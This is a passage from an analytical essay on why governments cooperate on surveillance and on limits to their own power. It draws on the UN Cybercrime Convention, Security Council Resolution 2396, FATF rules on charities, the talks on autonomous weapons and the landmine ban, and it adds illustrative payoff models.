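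Other researchers explain international authority without collusion. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation, where states give tasks to an international staff, from pooling, where they decide together and may give up their vetoes. They see delegation mainly as a way to reduce the effort of cooperating, which grows with the number of members and subjects. On this view, 193 governments need a secretariat for much the same reason that a large company needs managers. *Intergovernmental cooperation*, which covers Canada, Switzerland, the United States and the EU, argues instead that governments choose strong or weak joint institutions mainly because of domestic politics. This is closer to Wolf's view, though domestic politics can push a government away from a joint body as easily as towards one.

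Governments sometimes use joint bodies against domestic opponents, and Moravcsik shows in some detail how they can do it. We don't know how much of international cooperation this explains. Nearly all the evidence comes from Western Europe, where governments have unusually strong parliaments and courts to get around, and a ruler who has already closed his parliament doesn't need a joint body to get around it.

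### Four proposals in one negotiation

Governments can also pass a harmful text without conspiring, if they care somewhat less about their people's interests than about their own. Suppose each government adds half of its people's gain from a proposal to its own gain, and supports the proposal if the total is above zero. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these gains.

| Proposal | People's gain | Government's gain | Score | Consensus | Majority vote |
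|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police access to data abroad | −2 | +3 | +2 | Passes | Passes |
| Ban on mass surveillance | +4 | −3 | −1 | Fails | Fails |
| Hotline for AI incidents | +3 | 0 | +1.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Limit on AI weapons | +4 | −4 for leading powers, +1 for others | −2 for leading powers, +3 for others | Fails | Passes |

Under consensus, people lose 2 from data access and gain 3 from the hotline, a net gain of 1 over no agreement. Majority voting adds the weapons limit, which raises their gain to 5 if the leading powers obey a rule they voted against. The best result for people would be 11, with every proposal except data access. The governments in this example aren't malicious, but their consensus gives people very little of what an agreement could have given them.

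With these numbers, governments that care more about their people start accepting limits well before they stop granting themselves powers. The ban on mass surveillance passes once a government gives its people's gain more than 0.75 of the weight it gives its own, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. The leading powers accept the weapons limit once the weight exceeds 1, but data access fails only when it exceeds 1.5. A government that counted its people's interests as much as its own would therefore ban mass surveillance but still give the police access that harms people on balance.

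Elections can change the government's own gain as well as the weight. Suppose data access is worth 3 to a party in office and −1 to the same party in opposition, when the police answer to its rivals. A party that expects to be in office half the time gains 1 on average, so its score for data access falls to zero. If the ban on mass surveillance is worth −3 to the party in office and 1 in opposition, the party loses only 1 on average, and its score for the ban rises from −1 to +1. Governments that expect to lose elections could therefore pass the ban without becoming less selfish.

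The countries that gain from the weapons limit could also pay the others to accept it. If there are 5 leading powers and 20 other countries, each of the 20 could give up 0.6 of its 3 points. Each leading power would then receive 2.4 points, which is more than it loses. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, sees payments and linked deals of this kind as a common way to reach agreement, but points out that a country that hopes to be paid has reason to bargain harder or to send a negotiator who dislikes the agreement. Each leading power would claim to lose 6 points from the limit, and the others couldn't easily check.

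### What a veto blocks

A government that cares about human rights can use a veto to protect them, though supporters of the argument tend to think of vetoes as something authoritarian governments use against rights. Suppose one government in the example gives its people's gain twice the weight of its own. Its score for data access is −1, so under consensus it can block the proposal, then offer to withdraw its veto if the others also accept the ban on mass surveillance. Under the package, people gain 2 and governments neither gain nor lose, so the package scores 4 for this government and 1 for each of the others. The others do better with the package than with nothing. Under majority voting, they would outvote this government and keep data access without the ban.

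A universal body that needs consensus would also struggle to agree on new powers. If each of 193 governments had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the rest, the chance that none would object is about 14 per cent (0.99^193). In practice, a government with a mild objection often stays silent, because objecting would annoy allies whose votes it may need later. But the calculation suggests that premise 4 needs fairly complete agreement among governments, or objectors who care very little.

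Delay also does harm. Weller thinks governments avoid majority votes in international negotiations so that no country clearly loses, and that avoiding these votes increasingly weakens their ability to solve problems. Harstad, surveying the theory, writes that all countries may be better off replacing unanimity with some kind of majority rule, though the best rule depends on how different they are and how badly a majority could treat a minority.

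Whether deadlock protects people depends on what the police can already do without an agreement. They can't force a foreign company to hand over data, so a veto on a data-access agreement leaves people better protected. They can put cameras in their own streets without permission from abroad, so a veto on a surveillance ban leaves the cameras running. For an AI system, much depends on what its developer has already chosen. Deadlock among governments protects anonymous writers if the system refuses to identify them, but if it identifies anyone on request, deadlock leaves the police free to use it.

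### Three ways round an objection

A minister whose proposal is rejected in one place can try another. Hosein (2004), in *The sources of laws*, describes three ways international politics produces laws that affect privacy and civil liberties, often with little debate in the countries that adopt them. He calls them policy laundering, modelling and forum shifting.

Policy laundering means getting an unpopular policy adopted abroad and then presenting it at home as an international obligation. Suppose parliament refuses to let the police use the tool that identifies anonymous writers. The interior minister then proposes a common standard at a meeting of interior ministers, several of whom have had similar trouble at home. They agree that police in every member country should be able to use such tools. A year later she tells parliament that it must change the law because the country has agreed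 to the standard, without mentioning that she proposed it. Moravcsik's four resources all help her do this. Governments have used policy laundering to gain real surveillance powers.

Modelling means copying a law from another country or from a template written by an international organisation. A minister doesn't have to copy it, but if she does, she gets a finished draft and can say that respectable countries already have the same law. Copying is hard to prove. Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025) note in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* that governments around the world have passed dozens of laws against misinformation. Some governments may have copied others, but governments with the same worry could also write similar laws separately. Identical wording would be better evidence of copying, especially if it included a mistake.

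Vetoes are less reassuring when governments can shift forums, which means moving a negotiation to a body where the proposal has a better chance. If one of 193 governments blocks an agreement on data access, twenty others can sign their own. They may include the countries with the largest police forces and most of the world's data centres. The government that objected must then join on terms it didn't write, or stay outside while its police wait longer for evidence in ordinary cases. Its veto therefore gives it much less leverage than it seemed to, unless the twenty need something that only it can provide.

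Interior ministers are not the only people who can use these tactics. Campaigners for freedom of information have long given legislators foreign laws to copy, and more than a hundred countries now have a freedom of information law. A health minister whose parliament is close to the tobacco industry can get a restriction on tobacco advertising agreed internationally first. But when a body is open only to governments, a campaigner has to persuade a minister before she can use it, while a minister can use it right away.

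### Which agreements last

Governments also have to keep to what they sign, which gives the interests they share another advantage. Harstad uses a simple model in which every country benefits from each country's contribution to something they all want, which could be restraint in building weapons. In an example with ten identical countries, each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every country, and a country loses *x*²/2 by providing *x* units. A country acting alone provides 1 unit, because it would lose more than it gained by providing a second. If all ten do this, each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

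If all ten countries cooperate, each provides 10 units and gets 100 − 50 = 50. If one leaves, the remaining nine provide 9 units each, or 81 altogether, and the country that left provides 1. That country gets 82 − 0.5 = 81.5, so it has a reason to leave, and others have the same reason to follow. In this model, no agreement of more than three countries is stable. As Harstad acknowledges, many real treaties have far more members, so the model leaves out something important.

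One thing it leaves out is retaliation, which could keep North and South to their treaty on exiles. If countries stop cooperating once they catch a cheat, Harstad shows that full cooperation can last if

chance of catching a cheat ≥ 1/δ − 1

where δ is the value a government puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. A patient government, with δ at 0.9, will keep its word if inspectors would catch it 11 per cent of the time. One with δ at 0.6 needs a chance of 67 per cent. If δ is below 0.5, even certain detection isn't enough. A limit on AI weapons may fail here, since software is much easier to hide than a missile.

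Governments can enforce data access on each other more easily than the ban on mass surveillance. If South stops sending evidence, North can stop too, and South's police lose something they want. But when South watches its own population, North's ministers lose nothing, and North can't hurt South's ministers by watching North's population in return. Even perfect inspection would give South little reason to comply. The pressure would have to come from South's own courts and voters, or from foreign governments that cared enough to withhold something else. So some rules that protect people from their own governments would stop working after governments had agreed to them, while the rules that help governments would keep working.

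### International bodies and democracy at home

In 2009 Moravcsik, Robert Keohane and Stephen Macedo defended international bodies in "Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism". Moravcsik himself had shown fifteen years earlier how such bodies help ministers escape domestic control. They say that critics compare international bodies with an ideal democracy that doesn't exist. Real democracies have lobbies that get their way at everyone else's expense, majorities that mistreat minorities, and public debates in which false claims go unchallenged. Constitutional democracies already let courts, central banks and scientific agencies correct some of these faults, and the three argue that international bodies can do the same.

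They describe three ways this can work. International commitments can help a government resist lobbies, as trade agreements sometimes do. They can protect individuals and minorities by giving them rights that a national majority can't easily remove. And they can improve debate, because a government has to explain its policy to foreigners who have their own experts and no reason to flatter it. The authors don't say that every international body does these things, and they accept that some reduce popular participation without giving enough in return.

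Most people can benefit when a government escapes its domestic opponents, as in trade policy. Suppose a tariff costs each of 10 million households 10 pounds a year and gives 500 firms 60 million pounds in total. Households lose 100 million altogether, but hardly anyone will campaign over 10 pounds, while each firm gains 120,000 and can afford a lobbyist. Members of parliament therefore hear mostly from the firms. A minister who removes the tariff through a treaty that parliament can't amend has used the powers that Moravcsik described. Households gain 100 million pounds and the firms lose 60 million, which leaves a net gain of 40 million.

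Harstad gives a further reason for optimism. A government that may lose the next election can use a treaty to commit its successors to a policy it values, such as strict limits on surveillance. But a government can bind its successors to a bad policy in the same way. Harstad also reports that democracies appear more likely than other countries to join international agreements, and argues that cooperation can strengthen democratic institutions.

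The reply from Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik is strong where a small group has captured domestic politics. If large AI companies could persuade every parliament separately that safety tests would drive investment abroad, a joint rule would help governments stand up to them. But in the anonymous critic's case, the small, organised groups are the police and the firms that sell them tools, while the people who might one day want to criticise a minister anonymously are scattered and mostly silent. Judges and members of parliament protect her at home, but they lose influence when the decision moves abroad. An international court that she could petition would restore some of that protection, but governments would have to agree to create one.

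## What governments have agreed on surveillance and information

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a real counterpart to the invented proposal to give police access to data abroad. Governments negotiated it between 2022 and 2024, in a committee whose first session opened four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia and the Western governments taking part were on very bad terms. If premises 2 and 4 are right, they should still have agreed on police powers and left out whatever they disagreed on.

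### Russia's proposal

The Council of Europe, the organisation of governments behind the European Court of Human Rights, had already opened a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001. It defines computer crimes, gives police powers to obtain data and commits its members to help one another. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, reported in its explainer *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* that eighty-two countries had joined the convention by August 2026. Russia helped draft it but never signed it, and later wanted a global treaty to replace it, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*.

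Russian diplomats objected that the Budapest Convention threatened sovereignty by letting foreign police reach data across borders. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, writes in Just Security that he thinks Russia instead objected because it wanted governments to control what people could read, and most of the convention's members didn't share that aim. Seger is hardly neutral, but the draft treaty Russia submitted in 2021 supports his view, since it covered subversion, terrorism and extremism. EU Cyber Direct's *Russia's Vision for a Cybercrime Treaty* found some of the draft's provisions vague and inconsistent.

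Russia had lobbied for a UN treaty since 2010. Governments instead set up an expert group, which met seven times in ten years and never agreed on whether a treaty was needed. In December 2019 Russia went to the General Assembly, which voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with 33 abstentions. More governments opposed the resolution or abstained than supported it.

The opponents decided to take part anyway, and they helped set the rules. The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021) required the committee to seek consensus first, but otherwise allowed it to decide by two-thirds of the governments present and voting. The 79 governments that voted with Russia in 2019 were only 57 per cent of the 139 that voted for or against, so neither that coalition nor its opponents could have imposed a text.

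Russia, China, Iran and India wanted the treaty to cover many more offences, including speech deemed to promote extremism or threaten national security. A coalition of mostly democratic governments wanted a narrow treaty with more safeguards, and largely got one. At the last session the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft omitted the most dangerous crimes, above all terrorist and extremist ones. In a separate note, Russia argued that the governments opposing such articles had very detailed laws of the same kind at home. The note's first example is the surveillance part of the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which is better evidence of a shared interest in surveillance than of a shared wish to ban speech.

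On the final day, Iran asked for votes on removing human rights safeguards. Twenty-three governments, including Russia and India, voted to delete the most general clause, while 102 voted to keep it and 26 abstained. The committee then adopted the whole treaty by consensus on 8 August 2024. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December (United Nations, *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*, 2024).

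### The powers and the four-year threshold

Most of the treaty's police powers come from the Budapest Convention. The text that the United Nations (2024) put before the final session requires every party to give its authorities the main ones.

| Power | What the police can do |
|---|---|
| Preservation | Order someone to keep data they already hold, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Production | Order a provider to hand over stored data, such as a customer's name |
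| Search and seizure | Search a computer and copy what is on it |
| Traffic data | Record in real time who communicates with whom, and when |
| Interception | Record the content of messages in real time, for serious offences that national law selects |

These powers apply to the crimes the treaty defines, such as hacking, online fraud and sharing images of child sexual abuse. Parties must also make the powers available for other crimes committed with a computer and for collecting electronic evidence of any crime. But as Meduza explains, parties only have to be able to act on individual requests, for example by monitoring one user, and don't have to store every citizen's traffic.

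A party to the treaty can ask another for electronic evidence of the crimes the treaty defines and of any "serious crime", which means an offence with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison. National law sets the penalty, and the offence needn't involve a computer. Thailand, which signed the treaty in Hanoi, punishes insulting the king with up to 15 years in prison. A government whose maximum penalty for insulting a minister is three years could raise it to four and then ask other parties for evidence.

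Suppose the anonymous writer's country punishes insulting a minister with up to five years in prison, and her posts are on a server in a neighbouring country. The police call the neighbour's contact point (every party must staff one around the clock) and ask it to have her account records preserved. Her country then formally requests the records. If the neighbour agrees, the provider hands them over and may have to keep this secret, so she might not learn of the request until the police arrest her.

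### The safeguards

The clause that Iran tried to delete, Article 6(2), rules out reading the treaty as permission to suppress human rights, including free expression. Article 24 adds that the police powers must respect human rights obligations and proportionality. It mentions court review, stated grounds for using a power, and limits on its scope and duration. But these safeguards apply as appropriate and under each party's domestic law, which is close to the invented committee's phrase about "authorities acting under national law". A critique in Just Security points out that many countries let police intercept messages without asking a judge first, and that the treaty leaves them room to continue.

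The neighbour can refuse the request about the writer on the ground that insulting a minister is no crime under its own law, or that helping would harm its sovereignty or public order. It also has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish her for her political opinions. But it does not have to look for such grounds, and it may help even when her conduct would be legal under its own law. Negotiators also rejected a proposal to make political offences a ground for refusal, the exception that the SCO's members had narrowed in their own treaties.

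In the game about exiles, North is still free to protect South's critics. The treaty makes it easier for the two governments to help each other, but it doesn't require either to hand anyone over.

### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch, in *Next Steps for Mitigating Harm in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025), calls the treaty "badly flawed", and large technology companies, press-freedom groups and the UN's human rights office have also raised concerns. They fear that governments will pursue dissidents under the guise of ordinary police work. Just Security adds that Article 24's safeguards cover only part of the cooperation between countries. The article on police cooperation, for example, lets forces share data for "analytical or investigative purposes" without tying it to a particular case, so they could build shared facial recognition databases or feed software that predicts crimes.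 Security researchers, who break into systems to find faults before criminals do, also object that the treaty doesn't require governments to exempt them from prosecution.

Defenders of the UN cybercrime convention start by arguing that evidence disappears quickly. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), an article in a Dominican newspaper, points out that a suspect can delete data with one click, while a traditional request for legal help often takes too long. Ransomware has forced hospitals to suspend services, and a single scam can wipe out a family's savings. A country outside the Budapest Convention may have no legal way to get the evidence it needs.

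The four-year threshold is also less unusual than critics suggest, since it comes from the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime, which nearly every state has joined. The Budapest Convention sets no minimum penalty for the crimes on which its members share electronic evidence. But its members can decide which outside countries to invite, while any state may join the UN treaty, including states whose requests others used to turn down.

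Both sides could be right about the same ministry. Suppose it receives 1,000 foreign requests a year, of which 10 are aimed at critics, and its lawyers spot 8 of those. If the treaty triples both kinds of request and the lawyers then spot only half of the abusive ones, 15 critics a year are exposed instead of 2, but foreign police also get help with 2,970 ordinary cases instead of 990. More lawyers would reduce the number of critics exposed without affecting the help with ordinary cases, and the treaty leaves it to each government to hire them.

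### Signatures and ratifications

Just Security reports that 72 countries signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime at the ceremony in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, when observers had expected about 30. Vietnam, Russia and China signed first. The European Union, 13 of its members, the United Kingdom and Australia also signed. The United States didn't, and its State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the text. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime noted that big technology companies did not attend.

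The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime had 79 signatories and three parties in late July 2026, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists another 16 signatures up to the end of September, including those of India, Indonesia and Norway, for a total of 95. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatories by 4 December, but still only three ratifications. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

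The three parties, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all refuse to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treaty. The United States made the same reservation to earlier UN crime treaties, so this isn't only an authoritarian habit, though it is what one would expect from governments that dislike outside scrutiny. Qatar also rejected the three articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images shared without consent, saying that they contradict Islamic law and its own legislation, but it made no reservation about the police powers. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if someone breaks security measures to get data or has a dishonest purpose, which is roughly what security researchers wanted every country to do.

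Governments may share an interest in the treaty even though they have been slow to ratify it. The 2000 convention on organised crime took about two and a half years to get 40 ratifications, and almost every government has now joined it. Parliaments take time to approve treaties, and members of the Budapest Convention have less reason to hurry because they can already get evidence from one another. The United States probably has less to gain than most, because its companies hold so much of the data that other countries' police want.

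### Who got what

| Proposal | Main support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police powers over electronic data | Nearly all governments | In the treaty |
| Offences of extremism and subversion | Russia, China, Iran | Left out, but may return in a protocol |
| Deleting the general human rights clause | Iran, Russia, India | Defeated by 102 votes to 23 |
| Sharing evidence only of crimes that threaten bodily harm or large financial losses | Some negotiators | Left out |
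| Refusing help with political offences | Some negotiators | Left out |
| Protection for honest security research | Security researchers | Left out |

Premise 4 explains the first two results well. Governments kept the powers that nearly all of them wanted and dropped the speech offences they disagreed on. The premise doesn't explain the human rights clause, which also divided them. The clause survived because its supporters could outvote Iran, whose objection would have counted for much more if the committee had needed strict consensus.

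The last three results look more like a class interest. Each of these proposals would have limited the police in every country, and the democratic coalition that blocked the extremism offences didn't get any of them into the text. Some of its members wanted stronger safeguards, and Canada, New Zealand and Mexico were among the most eager. But most of the coalition's governments already had these police powers under the Budapest Convention, and probably few were keen to give any up.

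People outside government influenced the treaty. Just Security credits campaigners, companies and academics with making it more balanced than Russia's first draft. They could attend the negotiations but not vote, and several governments wanted similar things. They seem to have been better at keeping new offences out of the treaty than at limiting powers that elected governments already used. A simple class reading can't explain even this limited influence, because on that reading ministers wouldn't listen to campaigners.

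Campaigners may not keep this influence. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on the role of non-governmental groups in the conference that will oversee the treaty. Some proposals raise concerns about how long accreditation would last and whether speakers could mention particular countries, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). A ban on naming countries would make it hard for campaigners to discuss how a particular country's police use the treaty.

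### Passenger records and fingerprints

Governments agreed much more quickly on collecting data about airline passengers. In December 2017 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2396, which the United States had drafted. The Islamic State had just lost most of its territory, and governments feared that foreigners who had fought for it would return home and carry out attacks. The resolution obliges every UN member to keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists, collect biometric data such as fingerprints and photographs to identify them, and build the capacity to collect and analyse passenger name records (the booking details that airlines hold, such as itinerary, contact details and means of payment).

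The United States, Russia, China, Ukraine and Sweden all voted for it, although Russia had annexed Crimea from Ukraine less than four years earlier. Their agreement is probably the best evidence for premise 2 in the record on surveillance. Only 15 governments, the members of the Council, created duties for all 193 members of the UN, and no parliament had to ratify them.

The resolution requires respect for human rights. Most people would want an airport to recognise a returning fighter, but the UN has never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so each government decides who belongs on its watch list. Krisztina Huszti-Orbán and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, warned in a 2020 report that governments had been required to collect biometric data with little guidance on how to protect people from its misuse.

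Governments acted on the resolution. The UN's aviation agency adopted binding standards on passenger records in 2020, and the UN offers governments software to analyse them. Some democracies already had such systems, so for them the resolution mostly spread an existing practice. Independent courts could still limit these systems. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's own scheme couldn't keep every passenger's records for five years and couldn't use self-learning AI to pick out suspects. Countries without independent courts also set up passenger databases, but no such ruling protected travellers there.

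### Charities and terrorist money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the rules that governments use against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. Its recommendations aren't law, but more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow them and to let evaluators check that they do. If a country does badly, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list", and foreign banks then treat customers from that country with more suspicion.

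In October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the FATF declared non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and told countries to make sure nobody could misuse them. Some terrorist groups had raised money through charities, but the recommendation covered the whole sector, from mosques to human rights groups, and gave governments a respectable reason to find out who was funding their critics. In a 2012 report for the campaign group Statewatch, Ben Hayes found that only five countries had received the top mark on this recommendation. Two of them were Egypt and Tunisia, whose recently overthrown dictators had tightly controlled independent organisations.

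In a later example, Türkiye's parliament passed a law in December 2020 that the government presented as a response to an FATF evaluation. The law was nominally about weapons of mass destruction, but it also let the interior minister suspend an association's officers if they were being prosecuted for terrorism, a charge Turkish prosecutors had brought against many critics. This looks like policy laundering, but it didn't entirely succeed, because the FATF still put Türkiye on the grey list the next year and urged it not to disrupt legitimate charities.

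By then the FATF had changed its own text. In 2016, after years of lobbying by a coalition of non-profits, it withdrew the claim that the whole sector was particularly vulnerable and told governments to concentrate on the organisations at risk. In 2021 it acknowledged that some governments had used its standards to target non-profits unduly. In November 2023 it revised the text again to call for focused and proportionate measures that don't unduly disrupt legitimate work.

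So governments can correct a joint rule that harms their critics, even in a body whose only members are governments and a few of their regional organisations. But the first correction took nearly 15 years, while the original text took a few weeks. The revisions also didn't repeal any national law passed under the old wording, and a minister who likes such a law has little reason to reopen it.

### The code of conduct for information security

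Governments have agreed on much less about controlling information. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN Secretary-General a voluntary "international code of conduct for information security". Under it, governments would cooperate to curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". People would be free to seek and share information if they complied with national law.

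The wording was close to that used by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). Just Security notes that six SCO members agreed in 2009 to counter "harmful" information, including anything that "distorts the perception of the political system" of a member state. That description could cover a newspaper article about vote-rigging.

The United States and many European governments rejected the code. One objection was that it would let national law decide how much freedom people had, whereas the UN's 1966 covenant on civil and political rights allows a national law to restrict speech only when that is necessary for a recognised purpose. Opponents also thought that existing international law applied to cyberspace, and they didn't want governments to take over the running of the internet, which governments shared with companies, engineers and campaigners.

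In January 2015 the four sponsors, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, proposed a new version of the code. It referred to the covenant and its tests for restricting speech, and the passage on curbing information mentioned incitement to hatred instead of the spiritual and cultural environment. It still called for curbs on information that incites separatism or extremism, terms that the sponsors' own courts would interpret. Western governments weren't persuaded, and the General Assembly never adopted the code.

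Russia continued to present its later proposals in the same terms. In July 2024, the head of its delegation told the cybercrime committee that the committee was finishing the first international treaty on "information security", according to a statement by the Russian Federation. But the text contained almost none of the code's controls on information.

### Data access compared with speech

| Text | Subject | Governments behind it | Force |
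|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2396 | Passenger and biometric data | 15 voted for it | Binds all 193 UN members |
| Budapest Convention | Electronic evidence | 82 parties | Binds its parties |
| UN cybercrime convention | Electronic evidence | 96 signatories, 3 parties | Not yet in force |
| 2009 SCO agreement | "Harmful" information | 6 | Binds its parties |
| 2015 code of conduct | Information that incites extremism or separatism | 6 sponsors | None |

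Governments differ widely on what their citizens may say, and the split isn't only between democracies and autocracies. Governments that trust one another with their citizens' data also disagree. In 2003 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol to the Budapest Convention that targets racist and xenophobic material online. Fewer than half of the convention's parties have joined it, and the United States, whose constitution protects much of this speech, has not.

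Governments do agree on restricting some kinds of content. Hardly any government defends images of child sexual abuse, and in 2005 the Security Council unanimously called on states to prohibit incitement to terrorism. This agreement generally doesn't extend to criticism of governments, because an autocrat's definition of extremism could cover an elected minister's own party.

Governments will discuss a supplementary protocol to the cybercrime convention in January 2027, which gives supporters of information control another chance. China proposes making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI, and Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and certain statements about history, according to Anjum and Abdalla. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the law before they accept new offences. The United States considers the talks premature,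 according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

The convention has three parties and needs 60 before they can adopt a protocol. The parties must first seek consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt a protocol by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If 60 parties voted, 40 could adopt it and 21 could block it. Supporters and opponents of a protocol therefore both have a reason to ratify the convention early, though a protocol would bind only the governments that joined it.

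Russia may need the protocol less than its diplomats suggest. A government that can't get its definition of extremism into a treaty can still put it in its own criminal code, with a maximum sentence of four years or more. Once the convention is in force, that government's police can cite the offence when they ask other parties for the name behind an anonymous account. Some parties may send the name even though they never agreed that the posts were criminal.

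## When governments have accepted limits on their own power

Governments have jointly banned whole classes of weapons, set up a court that can imprison presidents, and let people sue them before foreign judges. If premise 4 were always true, bodies of governments would hardly ever restrict governments in these ways. Governments have also refused many similar limits, so a good explanation has to cover why they accepted some and refused others.

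### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once activated. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely doesn't fit this definition. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that works by consensus. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols that bind only the countries that join them.

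Members of this convention, who decide by consensus, have sometimes agreed to a ban. In 1995 they adopted a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. No army depended on such lasers, and all had reason to worry that their own soldiers would be blinded.

Many governments wanted to limit autonomous weapons too. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, approved a resolution on them by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Anews, describes the resolution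 as a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution was more cautious, asking the convention's members to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

The 163 votes probably overstate support for a treaty, because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. About 100 governments wanted binding rules soon, according to the Greek news site Infocom. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted just over 70 governments that had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that government experts were drafting. They included 66 of the convention's 128 members. If the convention decided by a two-thirds vote and every member took part, supporters would need 86 votes.

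The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed during the week. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but other reports agree with him on the main changes. The first row comes from his earlier article on the committee chair's proposal.

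| Date | What the draft would have had governments do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate for 15 days a year and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same, but with "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets beside weaker alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
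| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were out of the text by 3:30. Delegates told one another in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had proposed in early October that governments spend five years on a non-binding text. The experts now have two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says a binding treaty is still possible, but every member will also be able to veto that.

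This outcome doesn't fit premise 4 very well. Most governments wanted a limit on governments, and a few blocked it. Russia and the United States support opposite sides in many disputes, so their agreement here shows that rivals can share an interest in avoiding limits. But they share it because they are leading military powers. Military advantage is relative, so a government that expects to be ahead has more to lose from a common limit. Brazil asked for binding rules on behalf of 47 countries, and Algeria did so for the African group. Few of these countries could expect to build the best autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under a treaty and would be safer if others obeyed it.

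Military strength only partly explains the split. In October, France, which has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, was among 50 governments that called human control over the use of force urgent. North Korea and Belarus are not leaders in AI. China says it would favour a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls calculated ambiguity.

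Opponents of a treaty also have arguments that don't depend on wanting to avoid limits on their power. The law of war already requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapons they use. American diplomats have argued since at least 2018 that better targeting could spare civilians. And a democracy that obeys a ban may lose to an enemy that ignores it, since software is hard to inspect. These are good reasons to write a treaty carefully, but they don't explain why a government would refuse to start negotiating one.

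Governments that support binding rules could negotiate them outside the convention. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who thinks the governments most committed to such rules are increasingly prepared to leave the convention if it remains blocked. He compares this with the "Oslo Process", in which governments that had failed to agree on cluster bombs under the same convention negotiated a ban outside it in 2007 and 2008. They followed the approach other governments had taken to landmines ten years earlier.

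### Landmines

In May 1996 the convention's members agreed to tighten the rules on landmines but still let armies use them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. He hadn't cleared the idea with Canada's allies. Governments that disliked a complete ban could stay away, but they couldn't block others from signing it.

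Negotiators wrote the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, could speak but not vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew its proposals when the other governments wouldn't accept them. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty without the United States.

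The campaigners had useful allies in governments such as Canada and Norway, which wanted a ban and chaired meetings, and in Red Cross doctors, who could describe what mines did to farmers and children long after a war. It's hard to say how much the campaigners' seats in Oslo mattered, because the governments there had mostly decided to ban mines before arriving. The campaign probably had more influence earlier, when it helped persuade those governments to support a ban.

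Members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign's research arm, Landmine Monitor, recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and explosive remnants of war in 1999 and about 9 a day in 2013. By 2024 the figure had risen to about 17, as wars in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine left more explosives in the ground.

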